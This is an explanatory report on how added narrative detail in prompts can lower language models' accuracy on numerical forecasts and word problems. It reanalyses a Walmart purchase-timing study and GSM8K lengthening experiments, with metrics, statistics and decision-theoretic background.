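# Context as noise: how extra narrative detail in prompts can degrade language models' numerical and temporal predictions

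## What it means for background text to act as noise

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue any text it is given. People now use these models to produce numbers as well as prose, such as the days until a customer reorders, the answer to a word problem or the probability of an event. The input, or prompt, contains the question and the relevant numbers, and usually much more text, called context, such as product descriptions, customer histories or news. In *Is More Context Always Better?*, Cao, Morishetti and colleagues (2026) found that rich customer detail often made models worse at predicting when a shopper would buy again. They called this a context-as-noise effect, meaning a loss of accuracy when someone adds background text that should not change the answer.

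Their illustration is a household that buys milk after gaps of 5, 9, 7 and 6 days. The mean gap is 6.75 days and the median 6.5, so a sensible guess at the next gap is 6 or 7. Cao and colleagues put questions of this sort to models at three levels of context. For the milk household, prompts at those levels might read:

- Zero context: "A household bought milk at intervals of 5, 9, 7 and 6 days. Predict the next interval in days."
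- Medium context: the same, plus "The product is whole milk, one gallon, from the dairy section. The mean interval is 6.75 days and the median is 6.5."
- High context: all of that, plus "The last purchase was two days ago, on a Sunday. The household has shopped here for three years and usually orders in the evening."

### From a prompt to a number

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, and the model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Tokenizers differ in how they cut numerals. Llama 3 treats 578 as one token, while Qwen 2 splits it into 5, 7 and 8 (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*). *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3's tokenizer cut 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and that putting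 spaces between digits improved GPT-3's forecasts but worsened LLaMA-2's. The spaces carry no information about the future of a series, so the format of the input affected the forecasts.

The model then combines information across tokens through attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. From each token's vector the network computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

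$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V are tables whose rows are the queries, keys and values. The superscript T means that the table K is turned on its side, so that the product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of query and key. The number of entries in a key is d_k, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax converts scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive shares that sum to one:

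$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_n}}$$

Suppose the tokens "9", "7" and "milk" score 2, 1 and 0, which gives them attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weight on "milk" is small but never exactly zero, and it reduces the weight left for the numbers. The section "Evidence on why extra text shifts a numerical answer" examines this dilution. A model's answer depends on many sets of weights, however. The original transformer ran eight such operations in parallel in each attention step and stacked six layers of them, and current models are far larger.

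After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token. For the milk household, the model might put 0.45 on "7", 0.30 on "6" and the remaining 0.25 on other tokens. If each digit is a separate token, the probability of the answer 12 is the probability of "1" multiplied by the probability of "2" after "1". Since each answer is a draw from a distribution, Gruver and colleagues used the median of 20 draws as the forecast.

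A model that writes digit by digit may also start writing a number before it has worked out all of it. Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks on three-digit sums, written with the units digit first, and tried to recover the result from the networks' internal state just before output began. In the networks that wrote one digit at a time, they could recover only the first digit written. These were tiny models trained only on addition, so the finding is at most suggestive for commercial systems.

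Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. For the milk question, a model might add the gaps to get 27, divide by 4, and round 6.75 to 7. Each step becomes part of the text that the next step depends on. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that leading models needed very long reasoning even for basic calculations.

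Background text can therefore change a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed long passages of Shakespeare before Olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell much less, from 82.8% to 80.3%. On easier problems, a related Qwen model mentioned the passage only in brief remarks dismissing it as irrelevant, and the researchers found no sign in its reasoning that it was confused about the task.

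### Four kinds of added text

Shakespeare text placed before a mathematics problem is clearly irrelevant to the answer. Much of the text in real prompts is harder to classify, and the right way to handle it depends on what kind of text it is.

| Kind | Sentence added to the milk prompt | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant | "The store repainted its car park in March." | Keep the forecast |
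| Redundant | "The mean interval is 6.75 days." | Keep the forecast |
| Misleading | "An expert says the next interval will be 20 days." | Discount the claim as far as its source deserves |
| Weakly informative | "The household has shopped here for three years." | Adjust slightly, if at all |

Irrelevant text can stay close to the topic. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of reasoning models, generates its test material by prompting a model for a long document that echoes a problem's subject and style but leaves the correct answer unchanged. Researchers call any added text that doesn't help answer the question a distractor. Some distractors are misleading. *CaliDist* (2026), a method for judging how far to trust a model's answers, adds authoritative assertions, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a particular answer.

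Redundant information should leave a rational belief unchanged, a rule that *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) derives from the law of total probability. The mean of the four milk gaps follows from the gaps, so a perfect calculator gains nothing from reading it, but a model that would otherwise have to work it out might gain a lot. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea and gives the example of encryption. A coded message and its plain version contain the same information, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain one. The summary statistics in a medium-context prompt could help in the same way.

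Most of the high-context details are weakly informative. Cao and colleagues chose behavioural signals that conventional forecasting systems commonly use, such as the time since the last purchase, so calling them noise is a little imprecise. A model that changes its forecast after reading them has not necessarily made a mistake, and only the average error over many households can show whether such changes improve accuracy.

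Adding any of these sentences also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested the effect of length with true-or-false questions that each depended on two facts. The researchers padded the same question to lengths of up to about 3,000 tokens, using repeated copies of the key paragraphs, paragraphs from similar questions, or extracts from unrelated books. Average accuracy across five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68 at the longest setting. Accuracy declined with length even when the padding only repeated the key paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with that padding. For most models, the book extracts lowered accuracy more than the paragraphs from similar questions did, which the researchers had not expected. All five models are now old, and the size of the drop is probably a poor guide to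 current ones. But length still has an effect. Rodionov and colleagues report that inserting a few hundred tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on school-competition problems by 18%, and that longer insertions cut it by about half.

An experimenter who compares a bare prompt with a padded one therefore changes two things at once. A swapped-context control helps separate their effects by giving each case the text written for another, so the milk household might get the history of a household that buys dog food. Length and style stay roughly the same, but the content no longer fits the case. If accuracy is the same with the swapped text as with the right text, the model was not using the content.

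### What a perfect predictor would do

To say that a model misuses text, one needs a standard of correct use. Decision theory supplies one. Write h for the known numbers (the four gaps), C for the added text, Y for the next gap, a for a forecast, and L(a, Y) for the loss, a penalty that grows as the forecast misses. The symbol E stands for an average weighted by probability. For a predictor that uses information correctly,

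$$\mathbb{E}_C\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,Y)\mid h,C]\Big]\;\le\;\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,Y)\mid h]$$

The left side is the expected loss of the best forecast made after reading the text, and the right side is the expected loss of the best forecast made from the numbers alone.

To prove this, let a* be the best forecast without the text, say 6.5 days. After reading any particular text, the predictor can still answer 6.5, so the best forecast given that text has an expected loss no higher than that of a*. This holds for every text, so it also holds on average over texts. The average loss of a* over all texts is its expected loss without any text, which is the right side of the inequality. The two sides are equal when the same forecast is best for every text, as with the repainted car park.

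Informative text can reduce forecast error. Suppose the next gap is 5 or 8 days with equal probability. Any forecast from 5 to 8 days then misses by 1.5 days on average. Now add a note that predicts "5" or "8" and is right 75% of the time. Following the note gives an error of 0 days when it is right and 3 days when it is wrong, for an average of 0.75 days. If the note picked 5 or 8 at random, the best possible average error would still be 1.5 days.

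The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of the general result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

The theorem concerns averages, and a single tip can mislead, as Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now*. It also measures expected loss by the predictor's own probabilities, so those probabilities have to be accurate for it to apply to a model scored on real purchases. A predictor with false beliefs about how loyal customers buy milk can do worse after reading that a customer is loyal. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for a careful reasoner, such as someone who glances at an unmarked clock face and cannot tell exactly what they have seen. This is less of a concern for a prompt, which is an exact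 string of characters. The processing errors they cite from the economist John Geanakoplos are more relevant, and include taking a signal at face value and forgetfulness.

The proof also assumes that the predictor can ignore the text. Xu and colleagues call this condition optional ignorance and need it to guarantee that side information never has negative value. Training does not guarantee that a language model meets this condition. So when a model's average error rises with added text, over enough cases to rule out chance, the cause is how the model handles the text, since uninformative text could not raise the error by itself.

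For real models researchers use a more practical test. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, count a text x as useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(p(\cdot\mid z,x),z^*)\big]<\mathbb{E}\big[L(p(\cdot\mid z),z^*)\big]$$

where z is the past data, z* the outcome that later occurs, and p the model's forecast, expressed as a probability distribution. In words, expected loss is lower with the text than without it. They require L to be a proper scoring rule, a loss that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting its true probabilities. Text is most likely to pass when it is complementary, meaning that it holds predictive information the numbers do not already contain, such as "the family leaves tomorrow for ten days". The verdict is always relative to a model. If the text brings no improvement, either it held nothing new or the model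 could not use it, and the test cannot tell which.

### Measures of error

Which loss to use is a real choice. Take four invented households:

| Household | Predicted gap (days) | Actual gap (days) | Error (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, here (0 + 2 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 2 days. Tolerance accuracy (TA@k) is the share of predictions within k days of the truth, so TA@0 is 25%, TA@1 is 50% and TA@2 is 75%. If the forecast for household D had been 30 days, MAE would have risen to 7.25 days and the three TA figures would not have changed. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. It gives large errors more weight than MAE does, and is 2.74 days here. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value before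 averaging. It is 42% here, mostly because of household D.

These measures are minimised by different forecasts. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that the mean of a forecaster's distribution is the best point forecast under squared error, and the median is the best under absolute error. If the four past milk gaps were equally likely to recur, 6.75 would minimise RMSE, anything from 6 to 7 would minimise MAE, and 6 would minimise MAPE. Percentage error favours low forecasts because the error of a positive forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting compared a forecaster who knew the true process and reported its mean with one who always answered 0.05. The constant forecast had slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and far lower percentage error.

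A prompt that asks only for "the next interval" does not specify which of these targets the model should predict. Added text could shift its answers from roughly a median towards a mean, and so look harmful on one measure and helpful on another. A drop in accuracy on several measures is better evidence that the model is misusing the text.

For forecasts stated as probabilities there are two further measures, both of them proper scoring rules. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast that the household will buy milk within a week scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to a full distribution over numbers:

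$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}[t\ge y]\big)^2\,dt$$

F(t) is the forecast probability that the gap will be t days or fewer, y is the actual gap, and the bracketed term is 1 when t is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a model splits its probability evenly between 6 and 8 days and the truth is 7, the score is 0.5. A forecast of exactly 6 would score 1, because CRPS equals the absolute error when all the probability is on one value, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes. CRPS therefore puts single-number forecasts and full distributions on the same scale, in days.

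## The purchase-timing study that named the effect

Cao and colleagues at Walmart Global Tech, the retailer's technology division, named the context-as-noise effect in a four-page paper. They posted it in January 2026 and presented it at the ACM Web Conference in Dubai that April. They asked whether a language model can predict when a shopper will buy something again as well as a conventional forecasting model can, and whether its predictions improve when the prompt contains more information about the product and the shopper.

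### Data, prompts and rival forecasters

The researchers used two collections of grocery purchases. One is a proprietary set with 5,780 customers, 12 product types and more than 110,000 purchase records. The other comes from Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and has 2,661 customers, 10 categories and roughly 194,000 orders. Each prediction is about one customer's purchases in one category, such as dairy. The researchers dropped customer-category pairs with fewer than five purchases. They also report removing intervals longer than 20 days, which is hard to reconcile with their results.

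The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which is a current model. Each model read a description of a customer's past purchases and predicted the number of days until the next one. The prompts contained no worked examples, which is called zero-shot prompting.

The three prompts followed the pattern of the milk examples. The first gave only past intervals, the medium prompt added a product description and summary statistics, and the high prompt added recency (how long ago the last purchase was) and details of the customer's history with the store. The difference between medium and high is slightly unclear, because the researchers list "concise user history" as part of the medium prompt when discussing their results, but their prompt design puts customer history in the high one.

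The study compared the language models with two kinds of baseline. The simple statistical baselines were the mean, the median and the exponential moving average of past gaps between purchases. An exponential moving average gives recent gaps more weight. If each new gap gets half the weight, the average for the milk household (gaps of 5, 9, 7 and 6 days) starts at 5 days, rises to 7, stays at 7 and then falls to 6.5.

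The study also compared the language models with three machine-learning models trained on purchase records: a random forest, which averages many decision trees; XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors; and a neural network. Their inputs included past intervals, recency and how often customers buy in the category. The researchers trained them to minimise a loss that, at the median, is proportional to absolute error, which was one of the measures in the final comparison. The language models got no such training, and their prompts didn't specify which kind of error mattered.

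### What happened to the errors

The table gives MAE in days and TA@0, or exact-day accuracy, in percent.

| Data and model | MAE, zero | MAE, medium | MAE, high | TA@0, zero | TA@0, medium | TA@0, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proprietary, GPT-4o | 15.50 | 14.76 | 16.39 | 5.75 | 6.13 | 5.32 |
| Proprietary, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.17 | 15.39 | 15.66 | 6.38 | 6.15 | 6.20 |
| Proprietary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.17 | 13.85 | 14.11 | 5.98 | 6.55 | 6.75 |
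| Instacart, GPT-4o | 16.13 | 15.09 | 17.01 | 6.54 | 7.32 | 6.00 |
| Instacart, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.27 | 15.05 | 16.17 | 7.30 | 7.28 | 6.26 |
| Instacart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.18 | 13.93 | 14.42 | 6.22 | 6.02 | 6.92 |

MAE was higher with high context than with medium context in all six pairs of model and data set. The increase ranged from about 2%, for Gemini and Claude on the proprietary data, to 13%, for GPT-4o on Instacart. High context was also worse than zero context in five of the six pairs, and the exception, Claude on the proprietary data, improved by only 0.06 days. Medium context beat zero context in five of the six. GPT-4o shows this pattern most clearly, with its error on Instacart dropping by about a day when the researchers added the product description and statistics, then rising by almost two days when they added the customer details.

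RMSE and MAPE were also worse with high context than with medium context in all six pairs, so a shift from median-like to mean-like answers alone is unlikely to explain the rise in MAE.

The results for exact-day accuracy are less clear, with high context beating medium in three of six pairs and losing in the other three. Claude on Instacart predicted the exact day more often with high context (6.92% against 6.02%), but its average error rose by half a day, so its misses must have become larger. The results are closer to the MAE results when near misses count as correct. High context lost to medium in four of six pairs for predictions within one day, and in five of six for predictions within two.

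Gemini's MAE on Instacart rose by 7% from medium to high context, even though it spent longer on each prediction than GPT-4o or Claude. It took 15 to 19 seconds, probably because it writes out reasoning first, while GPT-4o took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds and Claude took 2 to 4 seconds.

### Where the paper's prose and its numbers disagree

Cao and colleagues write that medium context "consistently improves" both the error and accuracy measures, but the results were less consistent than that. GPT-4o improved on all six measures in both data sets, while Gemini's MAE, squared error and percentage error all rose with medium context on the proprietary data. Medium context beat zero context on exact-day accuracy in only three of six pairs.

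A bigger problem with the comparison to the simple statistics is that the next table shows the best result in each group. Its "best language model" is the best of nine combinations of model and prompt, chosen separately for each measure.

| Best result | MAE, proprietary | MAE, Instacart | MAPE, proprietary | MAPE, Instacart | TA@0, proprietary | TA@0, Instacart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
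| Trained model | 7.18 | 6.55 | 29.92 | 35.04 | 9.48 | 8.46 |
| Language model | 13.85 | 13.93 | 57.45 | 59.43 | 6.75 | 7.32 |
| Simple statistic | 14.25 | 14.52 | 55.41 | 56.34 | 4.42 | 5.90 |

The language models consistently beat the best statistical baseline only on exact-day accuracy, where all 18 of their results are ahead, although the researchers say they outperform it across both data sets and all metrics. On MAE, only Claude beats the baseline, by 0.4 days on the proprietary data and 0.6 on Instacart at its best. No language model beats it on percentage error. For most practical purposes, GPT-4o and Gemini did no better than averaging the gaps between a customer's past purchases.

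Cao and colleagues conclude that the language models draw extra information from the contextual descriptions. Claude's results support this only weakly, because Claude also beat the baseline on MAE with zero context.

The trained models were much more accurate than the language models. The paper reports a 92% advantage in percentage error, but that figure is how much higher the best language model's error was. The trained model's error was 48% lower. The paper's explanation is that a language model has to translate verbal descriptions into an internal form before it can make a numerical prediction. That can't fully explain the gap, because the zero-context prompt had almost nothing verbal to translate and the language models still had about twice the error. The trained models had also seen the outcomes for many other shoppers. A fairer test of reasoning about time would give the language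 models some of those outcomes as examples, which the paper leaves for future work.

### Whether chance could explain the increase

The paper contains no confidence intervals and does not state how many predictions each figure is based on. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the paper's published numbers.

All 33 accuracy figures for Instacart are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which would happen by chance about once in nine billion tries. The test very probably had 5,000 predictions, since each would then be worth exactly 0.02 points. The figures for the proprietary data similarly fit a test of 6,000. Both sizes are close to the number of customer-category pairs. For Instacart, 2,661 customers with an average of 1.87 categories each make about 4,980 pairs.

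Some differences in the first table are therefore tiny. Gemini's exact-day accuracy rose by three predictions out of 6,000 from medium to high context on the proprietary data, and fell by one out of 5,000 from zero to medium context on Instacart.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1−p)/n). With 5,000 cases, it is 0.5 percentage points at 15% accuracy and 0.35 points for exact-day accuracy near 6.5%. The difference between two such exact-day scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, ignoring that both come from the same shoppers. The largest change in exact-day accuracy from medium to high context was 1.3 points, for GPT-4o on Instacart, which is probably more than chance. Most of the other changes could be due to chance.

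The published figures are also enough to calculate a standard error for the MAE, because the variance of the absolute errors is the squared RMSE minus the squared MAE. GPT-4o with medium context on Instacart had an RMSE of 28.56 and an MAE of 15.09, so its absolute errors had a standard deviation of 24.2 days. Dividing by the square root of 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.34 days.

The comparison between prompts should be more precise than this, because each customer-category pair appeared under all three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for such paired comparisons:

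$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here A and B are the two conditions, and ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same cases. If a customer who is hard to predict with one prompt is also hard to predict with the other, ρ is high and the standard error shrinks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Cao and colleagues do not publish ρ, so the last column below assumes 0.9, a guess that is reasonable when both prompts contain the same past intervals.

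| Data and model | Rise in MAE, medium to high (days) | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error if ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proprietary, GPT-4o | 1.63 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Proprietary, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Proprietary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Instacart, GPT-4o | 1.92 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Instacart, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Instacart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

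A rise of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's rises on both data sets and Gemini's rise on Instacart exceed that threshold under either assumption. The other three rises exceed it only if the errors are strongly correlated, and they fall short if ρ is 0.5.

Many Instacart customers appear in more than one category, so their predictions are not independent. Miller shows that correcting for grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, but the correction here would probably be much smaller, because there are fewer than two categories per customer on average. All three models also made predictions for the same shoppers, so the six comparisons are not independent either. If they were, and high context made no difference, it would do worse in all six one time in 64.

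*LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to follow sequences of posts and dialogue, cites the result for the claim that "excessive context can harm interval prediction". The word "can" is appropriate because the evidence is strong for GPT-4o, fair for Gemini and thin for Claude.

### Errors too large for the data

The researchers say they removed intervals longer than 20 days, but the errors they report are too large for that to be true of the intervals being predicted. The mean, median and moving average of past intervals all lie between the shortest and the longest. If every interval were 20 days or less, these forecasts could never miss by more than 20 days, so their root mean squared error could not exceed 20. The lowest they achieved was 22.46 on the proprietary data and 27.97 on Instacart.

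Percentage error leads to the same conclusion. If every actual gap were 20 days or less, the average percentage error would be at least MAE/20. For Claude with medium context on the proprietary data, that minimum is 69%, but the reported figure is 57%. By the same calculation, some of the actual gaps must have been longer than 24 days.

The Instacart data allow long gaps between purchases in a category, even though the data dictionary, *The Instacart Online Grocery Shopping Dataset 2017 Data Descriptions* (jeremystan, 2017), caps the recorded time between two orders at 30 days. For example, a customer who orders every 10 days and buys dairy on every fourth order has a 40-day dairy gap. The cap does create a smaller problem, because a two-month absence counts as 30 days.

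The 20-day figure may be a misprint. The researchers may instead have filtered the past intervals in the prompts but not the outcomes. If so, customers would look more regular than they were, and the next gap would tend to be longer than their history suggests. A model trained on outcomes could learn to adjust for this, but a language model given no examples could not. Part of the trained models' lead would then have little to do with the ability to reason about time.

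The comparison between prompts still holds because all three were scored against the same outcomes. But it is less certain what the comparison measures. If the outcomes tend to be longer than the intervals in the histories, any prompt that makes a model guess higher will reduce its error, whether or not the model had a good reason to do so. Publishing the average forecast under each prompt would help settle this.

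### Whether the extra details were noise

The high-context prompt differs from the medium one in both length and content, and Cao and colleagues did not test these separately, either by adding neutral text of the same length or by running a swapped-context control. Length alone is perhaps not the most likely cause, though nobody has tested this. Levy and colleagues padded prompts to about 3,000 tokens in their experiments, and a few lines about a customer's history add far less than that.

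The name "context as noise" also implies that the added details, which Cao and colleagues call "temporally irrelevant", have no bearing on the answer. This is doubtful, at least for recency. Suppose eight days have passed since the milk household last bought milk. The usual forecast of 6 or 7 days is now impossible. The only gap in the history that could still recur is the 9-day one, so a good forecaster would answer 9 or more. Recency would be uninformative only if prompts always gave it as of the day of the last purchase, when it is zero for every household.

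The trained models' results suggest the same thing. Recency was one of their inputs, and the best of them had an MAE of 7.18 days on the proprietary data, against 13.85 for the best language model. This does not prove that recency helped them, since they had other advantages. The decisive experiment would be to train XGBoost twice, once on past intervals alone and once with the details from the high-context prompt added. If the second version were no better, the details would be noise for this task. The researchers don't report such a comparison.

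Other work on shopping gives some reason to think the second version would predict better. *Portrait of an Online Shopper* (2015) used 55 features to predict which of five time bands a person's next online purchase would fall into. The strongest predictors were, in order, the number of earlier purchases, the median time between purchases and the time since the first purchase. A detail like "the household has shopped here for three years" was therefore informative, though some of that information probably repeats what the intervals already contain, because frequent shoppers have both many purchases and short gaps. Gaps also clustered at multiples of seven days, which makes the day of the week relevant to an exact-day forecast. Age, gender and income helped very little.

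Two later papers from the Walmart group point to the same conclusion. *CASE* (Cao, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that places each product's purchases on a calendar, while most earlier models recorded only the order of shopping trips. The model can therefore change its recommendations as days pass without a purchase, and it outperformed strong competing models on four data sets. The design has other new parts, so the use of elapsed time may not explain all of the improvement.

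Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, gave language models and trained models the same 28 features and asked them to rank the products a customer might buy again. The features included days since the last purchase, the customer's total number of orders and how overdue the product was. The rankings were scored with NDCG@5, which is higher when the products the customer went on to buy appear near the top of the first five. On the proprietary data, XGBoost scored 0.716 and a neural network 0.730. Ranking products by how often the customer had bought them scored 0.674, GPT-4o 0.624 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.595. So the trained models could use information in the features beyond purchase frequency, while the language models did worse than if they had used frequency alone. On Instacart, GPT-4o beat the frequency ranking but not the trained models.

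In the same study, the researchers tried to improve GPT-4o's results by rewording the instructions and adding percentiles that showed whether each value was high or low for that customer. On the proprietary data, its scores fell on all nine ranking measures. This is weak evidence that the added text did the harm, because the test covered only 100 customers per data set and changed two things at once. Still, one might expect percentiles to help, since they are relevant and compact.

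If the customer details in the purchase-timing study were informative, the language models handled a useful signal badly rather than being distracted by irrelevant text. A higher average error is a fault in the model either way, but the remedy differs. Irrelevant details should come out of the prompt, while informative ones should go to a model that can use them, perhaps a trained forecaster whose output the language model then explains.

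Cao and colleagues favour distraction as the explanation, saying that the models gave too much weight to narrative details. Their evidence is a figure showing example predictions and written reasoning from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with highlights where the model relied on stable numbers or on the story. They do not report how often each kind of reasoning occurred across the thousands of predictions, and the examples come from the model with the least evidence of harm. Claude's MAE rose by 2% and 3.5% from medium to high context, and on the proprietary data it still did slightly better with high context than with none. GPT-4o, whose error rose most, does not appear in the figure. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its answer. Experiments on models' internals, covered in the section "Evidence on why extra text shifts a numerical answer", test the idea of diverted attention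 more directly.

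## Tests that lengthen the story and keep the answer fixed

Nobody knows exactly how much a customer's history should change a purchase forecast, so Cao and colleagues could not prove that the details they added were noise. School arithmetic problems have known answers that irrelevant details don't change. A shopper who spends $15 and pays with $20 gets $5 back, however long the story around the purchase is. Researchers can therefore add narrative or an irrelevant sentence to a problem and compare a model's accuracy on the short and long versions.

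Most of these tests start from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in its test portion. Researchers have added single sentences, pages of story and whole documents to such problems. Results differ a lot, partly because it is hard to add text without changing the problem.

### Stretching the whole problem

In *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noticed that the GSM8K problems GPT-3.5 got wrong tended to be longer than the ones it got right. They ruled out the possibility that longer problems were simply harder, because they found no significant trend between a problem's length and the number of steps it took to solve. One non-significant test is weak evidence for ruling out difficulty. Their main experiment is more convincing because it lengthens the same problems.

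GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrote all 1,319 test problems as longer stories, with instructions to keep the answer, the conditions and the order of the conditions. A single rewrite added too little text, so the researchers fed each result back in for another, four rounds in all. Average length rose from 77 tokens to 192, 302, 364 and finally 386.

One of the original problems is about a mother who buys cocoa for $4.20, laundry supplies for $9.45 and pasta for $1.35, and pays with $20. After two rounds of lengthening, the story takes place on a sunny Saturday in a supermarket busy with weekend bargain hunters. The mother has a careful list. The cocoa is for a chocolate cake her family loves, the detergent is for the week's washing, and the pasta is for Wednesday's dinner. She hands over a crisp $20 note and hopes the change will buy her children a treat on the way home. The prices are the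 same, and the expected answer is still $5.

The table shows the percentage of problems that four commercial models solved when the prompt asked them to think step by step.

| Model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.1 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 84.6 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4 | 91.1 | 86.3 | 81.6 | 77.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 83.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 63.4 |
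| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9 | 77.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 64.4 |

Across these models and four ways of wording the instructions, accuracy fell by an average of 15.3 points between the original problems and the fourth round. The average fall was 15.8 points without the wording that the researchers proposed as a remedy. Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, open models that the researchers had trained further on worked solutions, lost an average of 17.4 points. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024.

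Xu and colleagues also proposed two summary measures. CoLeG-E, where CoLeG stands for context length generalizability and E for efficacy, is the share of problems that a model solves in all four lengthened versions:

$$\text{CoLeG-E}=\frac{1}{|Q_4|}\sum_{q\in Q_4}\;\prod_{r=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}[\text{the model solves version } r \text{ of } q]$$

Q₄ is the set of problems that remain in the fourth round, and the bracketed term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. CoLeG-R, where R stands for robustness, simplifies to fourth-round accuracy divided by original accuracy. Claude 3 Opus scored 74.7% on CoLeG-E and 0.86 on CoLeG-R. The two metrics can rank models differently. Gemini Pro solved more problems consistently than GPT-3.5 (49.2% against 46.6%) but kept less of its original accuracy (0.76 against 0.80).

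### How much of the fall is damage to the problems

Three mathematics students checked every lengthened version of 50 problems, 200 versions in all. By majority vote they rated 185 excellent, 4 good and 11 poor (94.5% acceptable). One version rated only good changed the time needed to walk ten dogs "and take care of their business" into a half-hour walk. If 5.5% of all the problems were poor and the models failed every one, faulty rewriting would explain 5 or 6 points of the 15-point drop in accuracy. The share of poor versions could well be higher in the fourth round, because each rewrite starts from the previous one and inherits its mistakes.

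The students may also have been lenient. The paper presents the story of the mother as an example of excellent quality, yet in both lengthened versions she picks up a few more items, with no prices given, before she pays. Read strictly, these versions don't give enough information to work out the change, so a model has to guess that the question-setter forgot about those items.

The researchers then used two automatic filters to remove bad rewrites. One estimates whether each sentence of the original still follows from the longer text. The other drops any question that GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro answered correctly in fewer than 20% of 12 attempts. The researchers chose cut-offs that caught the poor examples the students had found, so those 200 versions cannot show how well the filters work on the rest.

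The second filter also removes problems that are intact but hard. Only 1,068 of the 1,319 problems remained by the fourth round, and these are probably easier than average, which makes the fall in accuracy look smaller. Undetected damage to the problems makes it look larger, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

The pattern across rounds suggests that length isn't the only cause of the losses. The first rewrite added 115 tokens, and three of the four models lost 3 points or less. The last added only 22 tokens, but all four models lost between 3.4 and 3.8 points. Repeated paraphrasing, which can make a condition a little less clear each time, seems a likelier cause of that last drop than the added length.

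### Comprehension and reasoning

To find out what had gone wrong, Xu and colleagues scored the written solutions in two ways. Their measure of understanding, called informativeness, compares the whole solution s̃ with the text of the problem p. A separate program converts each into a vector, and the score is

$$\text{informativeness}=\frac{1+\cos(\tilde{s},p)}{2}$$

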